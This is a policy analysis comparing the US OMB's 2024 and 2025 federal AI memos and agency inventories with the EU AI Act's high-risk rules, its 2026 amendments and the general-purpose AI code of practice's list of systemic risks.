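It also became easier to take a system out of the category. In 2024 the chief AI officer had to make the decision personally, with a risk assessment, and report it to OMB. Under M-25-21 an "appropriate agency official" can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency reports it to OMB only on request. Agencies must still publish a summary of each decision and the reasons for it.

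Friedler would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which she considers much easier to judge. That test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover a program that only sorts incoming forms by date. The 2024 lists offered a compromise, with a low threshold in areas OMB already knew were high-stakes and a higher one everywhere else.

### The case for a single category

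The main practical argument for merging the two categories is that it saves work. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the new system would probably be much easier for agencies "because you're only having to make one determination". The White House *Fact Sheet* on the new policies presented the single category as a way to track uses that need extra care because they could affect rights or safety.

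Using one category instead of two saved agencies some work, but less than it might seem. Under M-24-10, a system could be safety-impacting, rights-impacting, both or neither, but these four results led to only three sets of duties. Agencies had to follow no minimum practices for a system in neither category, nine for one that was only safety-impacting, and all fifteen for any rights-impacting system. Once an agency had decided that a system was rights-impacting, it needed to decide whether the system was also safety-impacting only to report both labels in its inventory.

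Merging the categories also removes a temptation to mislabel systems. With two sets of duties, an agency could avoid six practices by calling a system only safety-impacting when it was both. Agencies still face the stronger temptation to keep a system out of the rules altogether.

The drawback of a single category is that one list of duties has to suit both AI that controls a dam and AI that helps decide who gets benefits. OMB dealt with this by adding qualifications, so agencies must offer appeals "when appropriate" and seek feedback "where appropriate". Many of the rights practices in M-24-10 were qualified too, but they applied only to systems that affected particular people, so agencies had less room to argue that a practice did not fit. The public also loses information, because readers of an inventory cannot tell from a "high-impact" label whether the danger is an unfair arrest or a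 burst pipe.

Friedler and Selbst describe a Canadian design that uses four levels instead of one or two categories. Officials answer a questionnaire about a system's purpose, context and risks, and the resulting score determines its level. Each higher level requires stricter procedures. Safeguards can lower the score, so a department may be able to compensate for one kind of risk by reducing another. A fixed list of practices does not allow this. Under M-24-10, for example, having especially secure computers would not excuse a benefits agency from the disparity tests.

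### Separating the merger from the retreat on equity

Friedler and Selbst find more continuity between the memos than they expected. The 2025 memo keeps the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the public inventories and the rule that agencies must stop using noncompliant systems. They identify two major changes, a shift from individual rights toward risk regulation and a lower priority for equity and discrimination. Friedler contributed to M-24-10, the memo that was replaced.

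Their evidence for the move toward risk regulation is that OMB merged the categories and removed both the duty to notify people and the option to opt out. The merger is weak evidence by itself, because OMB kept human review and appeals, the practices closest to an individual right, and extended them to systems previously classed only as safety-impacting. Dropping the notice requirement is better evidence, because people can hardly appeal an AI system's mistake without knowing that AI was involved. A claimant would normally learn that the agency had refused her benefits, but might assume that a caseworker had read her file.

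M-24-10 was also less focused on rights than the contrast with M-25-21 suggests. Nine of its fifteen practices were general risk management, and OMB stated in a footnote that the memo did not "create rights or obligations for the public", a statement M-25-21 repeats. A person who never received the promised notice in 2024 could complain to the agency but could not use the memo itself to make the agency provide it.

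The retreat on equity had causes separate from the merging of the two categories. M-24-10 took its definitions of equity, algorithmic discrimination and underserved communities from a 2023 executive order on racial equity, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. OMB would have had to replace those definitions even if it had kept two categories. Three weeks after OMB issued M-25-21, Trump signed another order declaring that disparate-impact liability violates the Constitution.

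Friedler and Selbst report that the words "equity" and "bias" do not appear in the 2025 memo. They also note that in 2024 agencies had to correct disparities that led to "harmful bias" or decreased equity, even if those disparities were legal, while the 2025 memo refers to violations of civil-rights law and "unlawful discrimination". OMB could not drop civil rights completely, because they are written into the AI in Government Act of 2020, one of the laws that required the memo.

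Most of the lost protection came from policy choices that OMB could have made as easily with two categories as with one. The old memo had one instruction to monitor all covered systems and another to monitor rights-impacting systems for discrimination. Combining those may have been simple editing, which Friedler and Selbst accept as possible because the new memo is about a third shorter. But OMB could have kept the disparity tests for any high-impact system that makes decisions about people, and it could have required notice "when appropriate", as it did with appeals. Combining the two lists also did not require OMB to remove elections and education, or to narrow the presumption to systems that are a principal basis for a decision.

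### What the inventories show

Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. In the final 2024 inventory, they marked 351 of 2,133 uses (16.5%) as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both. In 2025, they marked 445 of 3,611 (12.3%) as high-impact. The number of marked uses grew by about a quarter, but their share of all uses fell.

Comparisons between 2024 and 2025 depend heavily on the 2024 count used. Reports that federal AI use grew by 105% start from an earlier 2024 count of 1,757 uses, which OMB later expanded. Growth from the final 2024 count was 69%. The earlier count included 227 flagged uses, or 12.9%, so the flagged share barely changed between that count and 2025.

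NASA's figures also distort the comparison. FedScoop reported that the agency listed 425 uses in 2025, up from 18, mainly because it had begun to include research projects. Only one of the 425 was high-impact. Without NASA, the number of federal uses grew by about 51%, and the share flagged as high-impact in 2025 was 13.9%.

Brookings made a better comparison by matching just over 1,000 uses that appeared in both years under the same agency and name. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 (85%) kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. The 32 included nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department and software to triage threats at FBI field offices. Eight other uses gained the label, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

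Among the matched uses, the number of flags fell from 207 to 183, or about 12%. If all of them had kept their 2024 labels, the flagged share for the whole 2025 inventory would have been 13.0% instead of 12.3%, so relabeling explains little of the fall from 16.5%. Most of the fall came from uses that were new to the inventory or that Brookings could not match. Agencies flagged only about one in ten of these.

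These figures do not isolate the effect of merging the two categories. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. They could also give this reason in 2024, but OMB had since made it easier to use. The comparison also leaves out 144 of the 351 uses that agencies flagged in 2024. Some may have ended and others may have changed names, and the comparison does not show how many kept their safeguards.

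Agencies decided that another 110 uses in the 2025 inventory were not high-impact, although they were in areas that OMB presumes to be high-impact. Wirtschafter told FedScoop that many agencies explained this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

The inventories are better evidence of how agencies labeled their AI uses than of what safeguards they had in place. According to Brookings, more than 85% of the high-impact uses operating in 2025 lacked some of the required information, such as details of testing, impact assessments, monitoring or appeals. Agencies had to publish the inventories by January 28, 2026, more than two months before the deadline for adopting the required practices, so a blank entry may mean that the work was unfinished or that nobody had recorded it. Friedler noted that the Department of Veterans Affairs had described its precautions in more detail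 in 2024 than in 2025. She said the department might still be taking the same care, but she was less confident that it was.

### Differences between agencies

The number of uses flagged depended more on the agency than on the change of categories. In the first 2024 count, Veterans Affairs flagged 145 uses, nearly two-thirds of the government's total, while the Department of Health and Human Services flagged 4 of its 271. Part of the gap reflects their work, since Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and treats patients directly, while Health and Human Services does much of its work in research, funding and regulation. But both departments applied the same definitions, and 1.5% is a low rate for a department whose mission is health. FedScoop reported that Health and Human Services' share of high-impact uses was again very small in 2025.

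Langevin found similar variety in the plans that agencies wrote to comply with M-25-21. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has its own framework for identifying high-risk systems, and the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's shared technology, has a safety team to review them. A small agency that supervises offenders was still working out its procedures. The problem predates the single category. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under the main federal AI policies.

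Few agencies had to meet the 2024 standards in full. Of the 227 flagged uses in the first count, 206 received extensions, which could last up to a year beyond December 1, 2024. OMB rescinded M-24-10 in April 2025, before the longest extensions would have ended, and gave agencies another year to adopt the new practices. A system flagged in 2024 could therefore run until April 2026 without reaching a binding deadline, so it is impossible to judge from the inventories whether the six additional practices for rights-impacting AI protected anyone.

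### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the seven practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that DHS and the Justice Department were among those lagging. According to its podcast page, *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*, Labor, Veterans Affairs, NASA, State, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some of their uses. An agency may remove a high-impact label because it looked at the system more carefully or just because it wants to avoid the work, and readers can't tell which from the published label.

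DHS posted its updated inventory in July, months late. FedScoop found that the department had generally filled in the missing sections on risk practices for its high-impact uses. It had also ended some uses and changed its account of whether others were in operation. The deadline thus had some effect even though DHS missed it. In October, however, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and its immigration enforcement agency still fell short of the administration's own minimal transparency standards.

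Classification is also still a problem at the Small Business Administration. In September, the agency's inspector general told it to classify its high-impact uses better and to set up an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

Hiring may be the most important test of the new threshold. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that in August the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants probably does not require extra scrutiny. Both OMB memos list hiring and pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to require it. Under the 2024 list, a tool that significantly influenced who got a job was presumed to be rights-impacting, and the agency would have had to compare its accuracy across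 groups and tell rejected applicants about it. Under the 2025 list, an agency can reason that a tool falls outside the category because a manager makes the final choice, even if the manager sees only the applicants the software ranked highest.

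## How the EU AI Act protects fundamental rights through product-safety rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 seeks a high level of protection for "health, safety and fundamental rights" in a single law. Unlike the US budget office's memos, it binds private companies as well as public bodies. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act* (2026), the legal scholar Marion Ho-Dac writes that the Act has a "dual rationale" because it is part of EU product-safety policy and also makes protecting fundamental rights a primary objective.

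The AI Act is written as product-safety law largely because of the EU's treaties. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU harmonize rules for things sold across its single market, and the EU has no comparable general power to legislate on human rights. Legislators therefore regulated AI systems much as the EU regulates elevators and toys, and added fundamental rights to the interests that a product must not harm.

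### Two routes into the high-risk class

A high-risk AI system may go on sale in the EU only if it meets set requirements. A system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first is by being a product, or the safety component of a product, that certain existing EU product laws cover and that an outside body has to assess before sale. Many medical devices qualify this way.

The other route is a list of sensitive uses in Annex III. It covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Other parts of the Act ban a few practices, including some kinds of manipulation, and require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage systemic risk.

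The product route depends on physical danger. The European Parliament and Council's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), defines a safety component as one meant to prevent risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A component that treats women worse than men without injuring anyone would not make a product high-risk. Annex III is mostly about rights, although it also includes power and water supplies. The two routes therefore roughly match the division that US agencies used in 2024.

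The Act applies the same core requirements to high-risk AI whether the main concern is safety or rights. The maker of an AI medical device has to look for bias in its training data, and a company selling hiring software has to protect it against attack. Under the 2024 US memo, by contrast, agencies had to measure disparities between groups only for rights-impacting AI.

### A hiring system from design to sale

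A hypothetical company sells software for ranking job applications, and its customers are a city council and a supermarket chain. Annex III covers tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates, so the software is presumptively high-risk.

Article 6(3) lets a provider (the company that develops and sells a system) exempt a system on the Act's high-risk list if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts résumés into a standard layout. A system that profiles people can never be exempt, and ranking applicants involves profiling them. The provider of a ranking system therefore can't claim the exemption by arguing that a manager makes the final choice, an argument open to US agencies.

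The provider's main task under Article 9 is to manage risk. It must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds it set beforehand. Any remaining risk must be acceptable. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs in a trial, and the software shortlists 100 of the men and 80 of the women. The women's success rate is 80% of the men's. The Act doesn't specify an acceptable gap, so the system would pass if the provider had set the minimum at 75%.

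Even within the rights category, one right can conflict with another. Testing for bias, for example, can affect privacy, because a provider can't easily compare error rates by ethnicity without knowing people's ethnicity. The Act permits providers of high-risk systems to use such data only when other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, and they must delete it afterward. The 2026 law extended this permission to employers using these systems and to AI outside the high-risk class, but did not require bias testing in either case. The European Center for Not-for-profit Law's *AI Omnibus* (2026) objects that this undermines the principle of collecting as little personal data as possible.

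The hiring company next carries out a conformity assessment, checking for itself that the system meets the requirements. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. The company writes the technical file, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark also used on electrical goods and registers the system in an EU database. If it has followed a harmonized standard, a technical specification that the EU has recognized, authorities must presume that the system complies with the requirements the standard covers.

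A medical device with an AI safety component gets more outside scrutiny than an AI hiring system, because product law already requires it. The EU therefore relies more on self-assessment to prevent discrimination in hiring than to prevent injuries from many medical devices.

### Who has to assess the effect on rights

The council and the supermarket are deployers, the Act's word for organizations that use an AI system. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, deployers must tell workers and their representatives before bringing a high-risk system into the workplace, and must tell people when such a system plays a part in decisions about them. A rejected applicant would at least learn that software was involved. People dealing with US agencies lost that protection in 2025.

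Only the council must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty falls on public bodies, private entities providing public services, and deployers of two listed kinds of financial system. The law firm Freshfields describes the two kinds as credit scoring and as risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Private entities count if they perform public-interest tasks in areas such as education, healthcare, social services and housing, according to the Commission's *Recital 96*.

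The council has to describe how it will use the software and how often, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what applicants can do if it fails. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The supermarket has no such duty, even if it screens fifty times as many people with the same software.

Article 27 also has two exemptions for safety-related systems. It applies only to systems on the Annex III list, and it excludes the critical infrastructure systems on that list. A European hospital that installed a sepsis alarm would not normally have to make an Article 27 assessment, because the alarm would usually be a medical device, which becomes high-risk through product law. A public hospital that used AI to hire nurses would have to make one. The alarm's provider still has to consider discrimination when it designs the system, but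 it knows less about the hospital's patients than the hospital does.

### Who inspects, and who can only ask

Market surveillance authorities enforce the rules after a system is sold. They can demand documents, order corrections and take the system off the market. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. An applicant who suspects a breach can complain to an authority, but the authority does not award compensation.

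According to CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, a German draft law gave the leading role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy. For policing, migration and the courts, the Act instead requires states to choose a data protection authority or a body with similar independence, so a rights specialist can have the inspector's powers in those areas.

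Equality bodies normally handle hiring discrimination by helping victims and, in some countries, bringing cases. Article 77 gives these bodies access to documents made under the Act, as it does for data protection authorities and others that enforce rights law. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether someone has broken rights law, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organize tests of a high-risk system. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and with the body's close involvement, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*.

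For the hiring software, an equality body could ask for the provider's bias results and then for a new test on local applicants, but it could not withdraw the software. A market surveillance authority that finds a risk to rights must inform the Article 77 bodies and cooperate with them. It can order changes even to a system that has a CE mark and meets every requirement of the Act.

Equality bodies asked for stronger links while the Act was still a draft. Equinet (2023), their European network, warned of "two parallel enforcement mechanisms with divergent or even contradictory findings". For example, the inspector might accept the 80% ratio while the equality body found discrimination. The final Act requires cooperation but doesn't bind either body to the other's findings.

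### How many bodies, and with what staff

EU member states had until November 2, 2024 to name their Article 77 bodies. Six months after the deadline, 25 of the 27 states had named a total of 210 bodies, according to the Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis (2025). Italy and Hungary had named none. The numbers ranged from 2 in Slovakia to 22 in Spain, with 9 in Bulgaria and 14 in Portugal, according to *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act* (Kroet, 2025).

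These figures are a poor measure of protection. The Law Society of Ireland's *Nine bodies to supervise EU's AI Act* lists the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission and the Data Protection Commission, but also the Environmental Protection Agency and the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces. Most of the nine could do little for a job applicant. Spain's 22 could reflect a serious commitment or just many regional offices.

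The counts also leave out staff. The best evidence on resources is *The contribution of national fundamental rights bodies* (2026), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. It reports that many of these bodies persistently lack money and capacity, often because governments gave them more tasks without more resources. It cites a 2025 Belgian government agreement to cut the budget of the equality body Unia by 25%. The Council of Europe has been running a project to equip equality bodies in Belgium, Finland and Portugal to detect discrimination by AI.

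The Act requires inspectors to have adequate technical, financial and human resources, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains, and expertise that includes fundamental rights. It sets no equivalent requirement for Article 77 bodies, although separate EU directives set standards for equality bodies.

Many governments were slow to appoint inspectors. Some had not formally settled their choices a week before the deadline of August 2, 2025, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025). A year later, Denmark still had no national supervisor and no route for complaints, according to *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) in the Danish newspaper B.T.

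### What the 2026 amending law changed

The EU amended the Act before most of its rules for high-risk systems had applied. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. The European Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees had handled it jointly (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

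| Rule | Original Act | After the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27: overlap with a data protection assessment | The rights assessment "shall complement" the existing one | The deployer may cross-refer to the existing one or copy parts of it |
| Article 77: where a rights body applies for documents | Direct power of access; the body informs the market surveillance authority | Through the market surveillance authority, which obtains them if necessary |
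| Article 77: what it can obtain | Documents about Annex III systems | Any information or documents held under the Act that it needs for its mandate |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The change to Article 27 looks modest. EU data protection law already requires an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data, and the council would probably have to carry one out for its hiring software. The old wording, which the data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, was also meant to avoid duplicate work. ECNL welcomed the decision to keep the rights assessment and had recommended cross-references.

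EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine organizations including ECNL, notes that in practice most data protection assessments concentrate on data security. A council that uses AI to rank applicants might describe in that assessment how it protects their files, refer to it in its fundamental rights impact assessment, and never check whether the ranking disadvantages women. Much will depend on the questionnaire that the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, has to write. If it has separate questions about each affected group, deployers will not be able to answer them by referring to a page on encryption.

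The legislators describe the change to Article 77 as a way to strengthen cooperation. They say that rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to demand information directly from a company, and the new text requires both kinds of authority to help each other. EDRi and its partners reply that sending requests through an intermediary will cause delay and weaken independent oversight, especially of police and migration systems.

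Both accounts are partly right. The new power covers more systems, and an inspector may get an answer from a company that would ignore a small equality body. But the equality body now depends on an authority with its own priorities, and the only time limit is "without undue delay". The change does most harm to equality bodies without strong powers under national law, because they lose their direct route to companies, and it does little to those that have such powers.

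The AI Office in Brussels, rather than national authorities, now has sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, but not hiring. If a large AI developer sold a recruitment tool based on its own model, the office that oversees catastrophic risks from advanced models would also enforce the Act's rules on bias in that tool. The legislators call for the office to have more permanent staff with "in-depth competences and technical expertise", but do not mention equality law.

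An equality body in Lisbon could presumably request the file from the AI Office, since the office acts as a market surveillance authority under the Act. But Article 77 doesn't mention the office, and a separate article limits the use of information gathered under the office's investigative powers to "the purpose of this Regulation". The equality body would want the file to enforce discrimination law, so a company might contest the transfer.

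The postponement matters more in the short term than either amendment. The legislators say it was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which would have left companies with higher costs and uncertain rules. EDRi and its partners respond that the EU should have fixed those problems with guidance and funding. Neither side disputes that the preparations were late. Some of the delay came from governments that missed the Act's deadlines, and people subject to AI decisions must wait longer for its protections.

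Systems already on sale get longer to comply. If the hiring company sells its first copy before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling the same model after that date, and the high-risk duties will apply only if it significantly changes the design. The supermarket could use that version indefinitely without meeting them. For systems intended for public authorities, such as the council's, both provider and deployer must comply by August 2, 2030. ECNL expects providers to rush products to market before the December 2027 deadline. Hiring software changes often, so companies and inspectors are likely to argue over which updates count as significant.

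Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights ask for documents made under the Act. Most providers of high-risk systems don't yet have to write these documents, so there is still little to request.

The same law moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must add matching requirements to the separate machinery law by August 2028. The legislators wanted to remove overlapping rules and promised consistent protection. EDRi and its partners doubt that machinery law can deal with bias or the surveillance of workers. The text partly supports their concern because it requires the Commission to add "health and safety requirements", though these must reflect the Act's own rules. Software that monitors or evaluates workers is also on the Annex III list, so it should remain covered even if a factory connects it to a machine.

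### Whether product-safety methods suit rights

A maker of elevator cables can test how much weight they hold and add a safety margin. Critics of the Act's approach argue that rights have no comparable margin. In the hiring trial, the women's success rate was 80% of the men's. EU equality law sets no fixed minimum for that ratio. If a criterion puts women at a particular disadvantage, the employer has to show that the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

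Suppose the software favors applicants with recent driving experience. The supermarket might justify this for delivery drivers, but the council could hardly justify it for office clerks. The same preference might then be lawful for one customer and unlawful for the other. The provider can't tell which before selling the software, because that depends on a job it knows little about. The council's assessment could catch the problem, but Article 27 doesn't generally require private employers to do one.

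Critics also question whether standards bodies have the expertise to decide such matters. Engineers and company representatives do much of the writing of technical standards, and a committee can specify how to measure a gap without being competent to decide how large a gap the law allows. Equality bodies have some access to the process. *Artificial Intelligence and Equality* describes Equinet's liaison role in the European committee drafting the Act's standards, which lets it contribute but not vote. The EU's rights agency is a permanent member of the Act's Advisory Forum (FRA, 2026), but three of the other four permanent members are standards bodies. The forum was due to first meet on June 19, 2026, three days after Parliament voted for the amendments.

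Supporters of advance checks can point out that a rejected applicant, like the patient whose sepsis alarm never sounded, cannot see the pattern across many cases. The provider and the employers hold the figures that would reveal it. A duty to calculate and record those figures helps even if nobody complains, and it gives evidence to those who do. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), which the German anti-discrimination agency paid for, guides equality bodies in using the Act this way.

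The two arguments are compatible as long as nobody treats conformity with the Act as proof that a system respects rights. A system that meets a harmonized standard is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers, but discrimination law still applies, and a court could rule against an employer whose software passed every test.

Product-safety methods protect rights better when the forbidden result is much the same everywhere. The 2026 law prohibits the sale of AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is their purpose or if it is a foreseeable and repeatable result that the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent. This ban and a parallel one on child sexual abuse material apply from December 2, 2026. The ban on intimate images protects dignity and privacy, but its test of foreseeable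 misuse and adequate safeguards comes from product safety. A provider can check whether its image generator produces the banned images without knowing who the customer is. Checking in advance is valuable because a victim can usually complain only after the image exists. The wording still involves a judgment about rights, since EDRi and its partners warn that a broad ban could lead companies to block lawful adult material.

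For hiring and similar uses, the practical weakness may be self-assessment. FRA (2025) found that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. The study drew on 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. Riehle's *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* summarizes the study as concluding that self-assessments are often insufficient because people lack knowledge or may do only the minimum. Thirty-eight interviews are too few to show how common the problem is across Europe, and the high-risk duties had not yet begun. Still, the hiring company will assess itself, and the supermarket will not have to check that assessment.

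## Which risks the EU code for general-purpose models makes developers assess

A company that sells hiring software may have built it on a general-purpose model that another company trained. The AI Act has separate rules for the model's developer, and a code of practice explains how to follow them. The code lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess, and discrimination is not one of them. An earlier draft required developers to assess it too, and several of the politicians who negotiated the Act protested when the drafters took it off the list.

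### What the code is and whom it binds

The European Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025. Independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,400 companies, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders, according to *The GPAI [general-purpose AI] Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025).

Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the legal duties it covers. Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply, while others must show it some other way. Under the code's own terms, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

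The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models, but its Safety and Security chapter, which contains the list of risks, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can add other models to this category. The experts who led the drafting said in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

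Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to *GPAI Code of Practice*, an assessment by ALLAI, a Dutch organization that helped draft the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code could harm innovation in Europe, but Article 55 still applies to any Meta model with systemic risk.

### A definition that mentions rights

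Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that depend on the models.

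The code's drafters relied on the Act's wording about high-impact capabilities, and their critics on its mention of fundamental rights. The critics could also cite Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which mentions harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.

### How discrimination became optional

Every draft of the code divided risks into two groups. According to *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), the third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination out of the compulsory group and renamed the other group from "additional" to "optional". Lazaro Cabrera and Harris belonged to the large working group that commented on the drafts, and Caroli had helped write the Act as a European Parliament staff member.

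The optional group also included privacy, free expression, child sexual abuse material, intimate images made or shared without consent, environmental damage and threats to democratic processes. Four risks remained compulsory: mass-casualty weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

According to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a paper from the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), developers had to consider any reasonably foreseeable risk on the optional list. But they were to select a risk for full assessment only if it was specific to their model's high-impact capabilities. CDT argued that this condition discouraged developers from assessing risks to rights.

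Several other safeguards depended on that selection. Developers had to define risk levels, including an unacceptable level, only for the four compulsory risks. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks the developer had identified, and did not have to look for any it had left out.

### The wording of the final code

The final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, no longer has an optional list. Under Measure 2.1, "Signatories will identify" systemic risks in two ways. They must include "the specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4", which are the same four as in March:

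- **Mass-casualty weapons.** The model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to design or obtain.
- **Loss of control.** The risk is of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
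- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could enable the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting with "a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic". Appendix 1.1 gives five types of risk to use for this list, including "Risks to fundamental rights". It also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon when compiling the list", such as risks to non-discrimination, privacy and free expression, and risks from concentration of power.

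The developer then analyzes each risk on the list and decides which are systemic. Under Appendix 1.2.1, a systemic risk has three "essential characteristics": it has a significant impact on the EU market, it can spread at scale, and it "is specific to high-impact capabilities". A developer therefore has to consider discrimination but can drop it by concluding that less capable models discriminate too. It cannot drop any of the four named risks this way.

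The final code still contains the condition that CDT objected to in March, which determines whether a rights risk is considered beyond the initial list. ALLAI welcomed the final text because it "no longer treats fundamental rights risks as secondary", but that is true only of the initial list.

If a risk stays on the list, the developer must describe how it could happen, evaluate the model for it, estimate the risk and keep monitoring it after release. The developer must also decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it sets itself, and reduce any risk that is not. ALLAI objects that companies should not decide how much systemic risk is acceptable. A developer that drops discrimination from the list does not have to take any of these steps for discrimination.

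Some rights questions can still come up when developers assess the four named risks. Samwald and colleagues list "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that can be a source of systemic risk, and their definition of manipulation covers exploiting people because of a protected characteristic.

Developers also have to report serious incidents, including violations of fundamental rights. According to ALLAI, they have 15 days to report a rights violation after learning that their model was involved, but only two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that has never tested for discrimination will probably be slower to learn of it.

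### The drafters' case for a narrow list

The drafters argued mainly from the law. In their July 2025 statement, they called a link to frontier capabilities "the core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk and asked the Commission to announce that it would apply the systemic risk duties only to risks with such a link. They made this request on the day they published the final text, so they evidently still held this view of the definition after giving rights a larger place in the code.

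They also argued, in a passage of the third draft quoted by CDT, that the optional risks, including those to rights, were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as those on data protection and online platforms. Part of the reasoning was that harm to rights shows up more clearly in a finished product. For example, a model can affect a job applicant's chances only once someone puts it in a hiring tool, and the toolmaker knows more about the job than the model's developer does.

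The drafters also had a practical reason. An explainer for the third draft said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a kind of safety framework that many companies already had. A list close to existing practice would attract more signatures. The drawback is that companies had chosen which dangers those frameworks covered before the law required anything of them.

A later event gives some support to the argument about other laws. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexually explicit images that people had made with its Grok tool. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. At the time, it could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on models.

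But X is a social network as well as a place to use an AI model. CDT had pointed out in March 2025 that the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A developer that only sells other companies access to its model would not have to carry one out under that law.

### The reply from negotiators and civil society

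On March 25, 2025, the Act's lead negotiators published a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Civil society groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights, then signed their own letter, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning*.

Both letters argued that the drafters had misread the Act. The negotiators said that a model's capabilities or reach determine whether its developer has extra duties. A developer with those duties, they said, must assess every systemic risk from the model, including risks to rights, even if the risk doesn't come from the model's most advanced abilities.

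Article 3(65) is a problem for both sides. The phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" describes the risk, not the model, so it would be redundant if it served only to select models. But if harm to rights hardly ever comes from frontier capabilities, legislators had little reason to mention rights in the definition. The negotiators know what they meant, but a letter written after the Act became law cannot change its wording, and only the EU's courts could settle the question.

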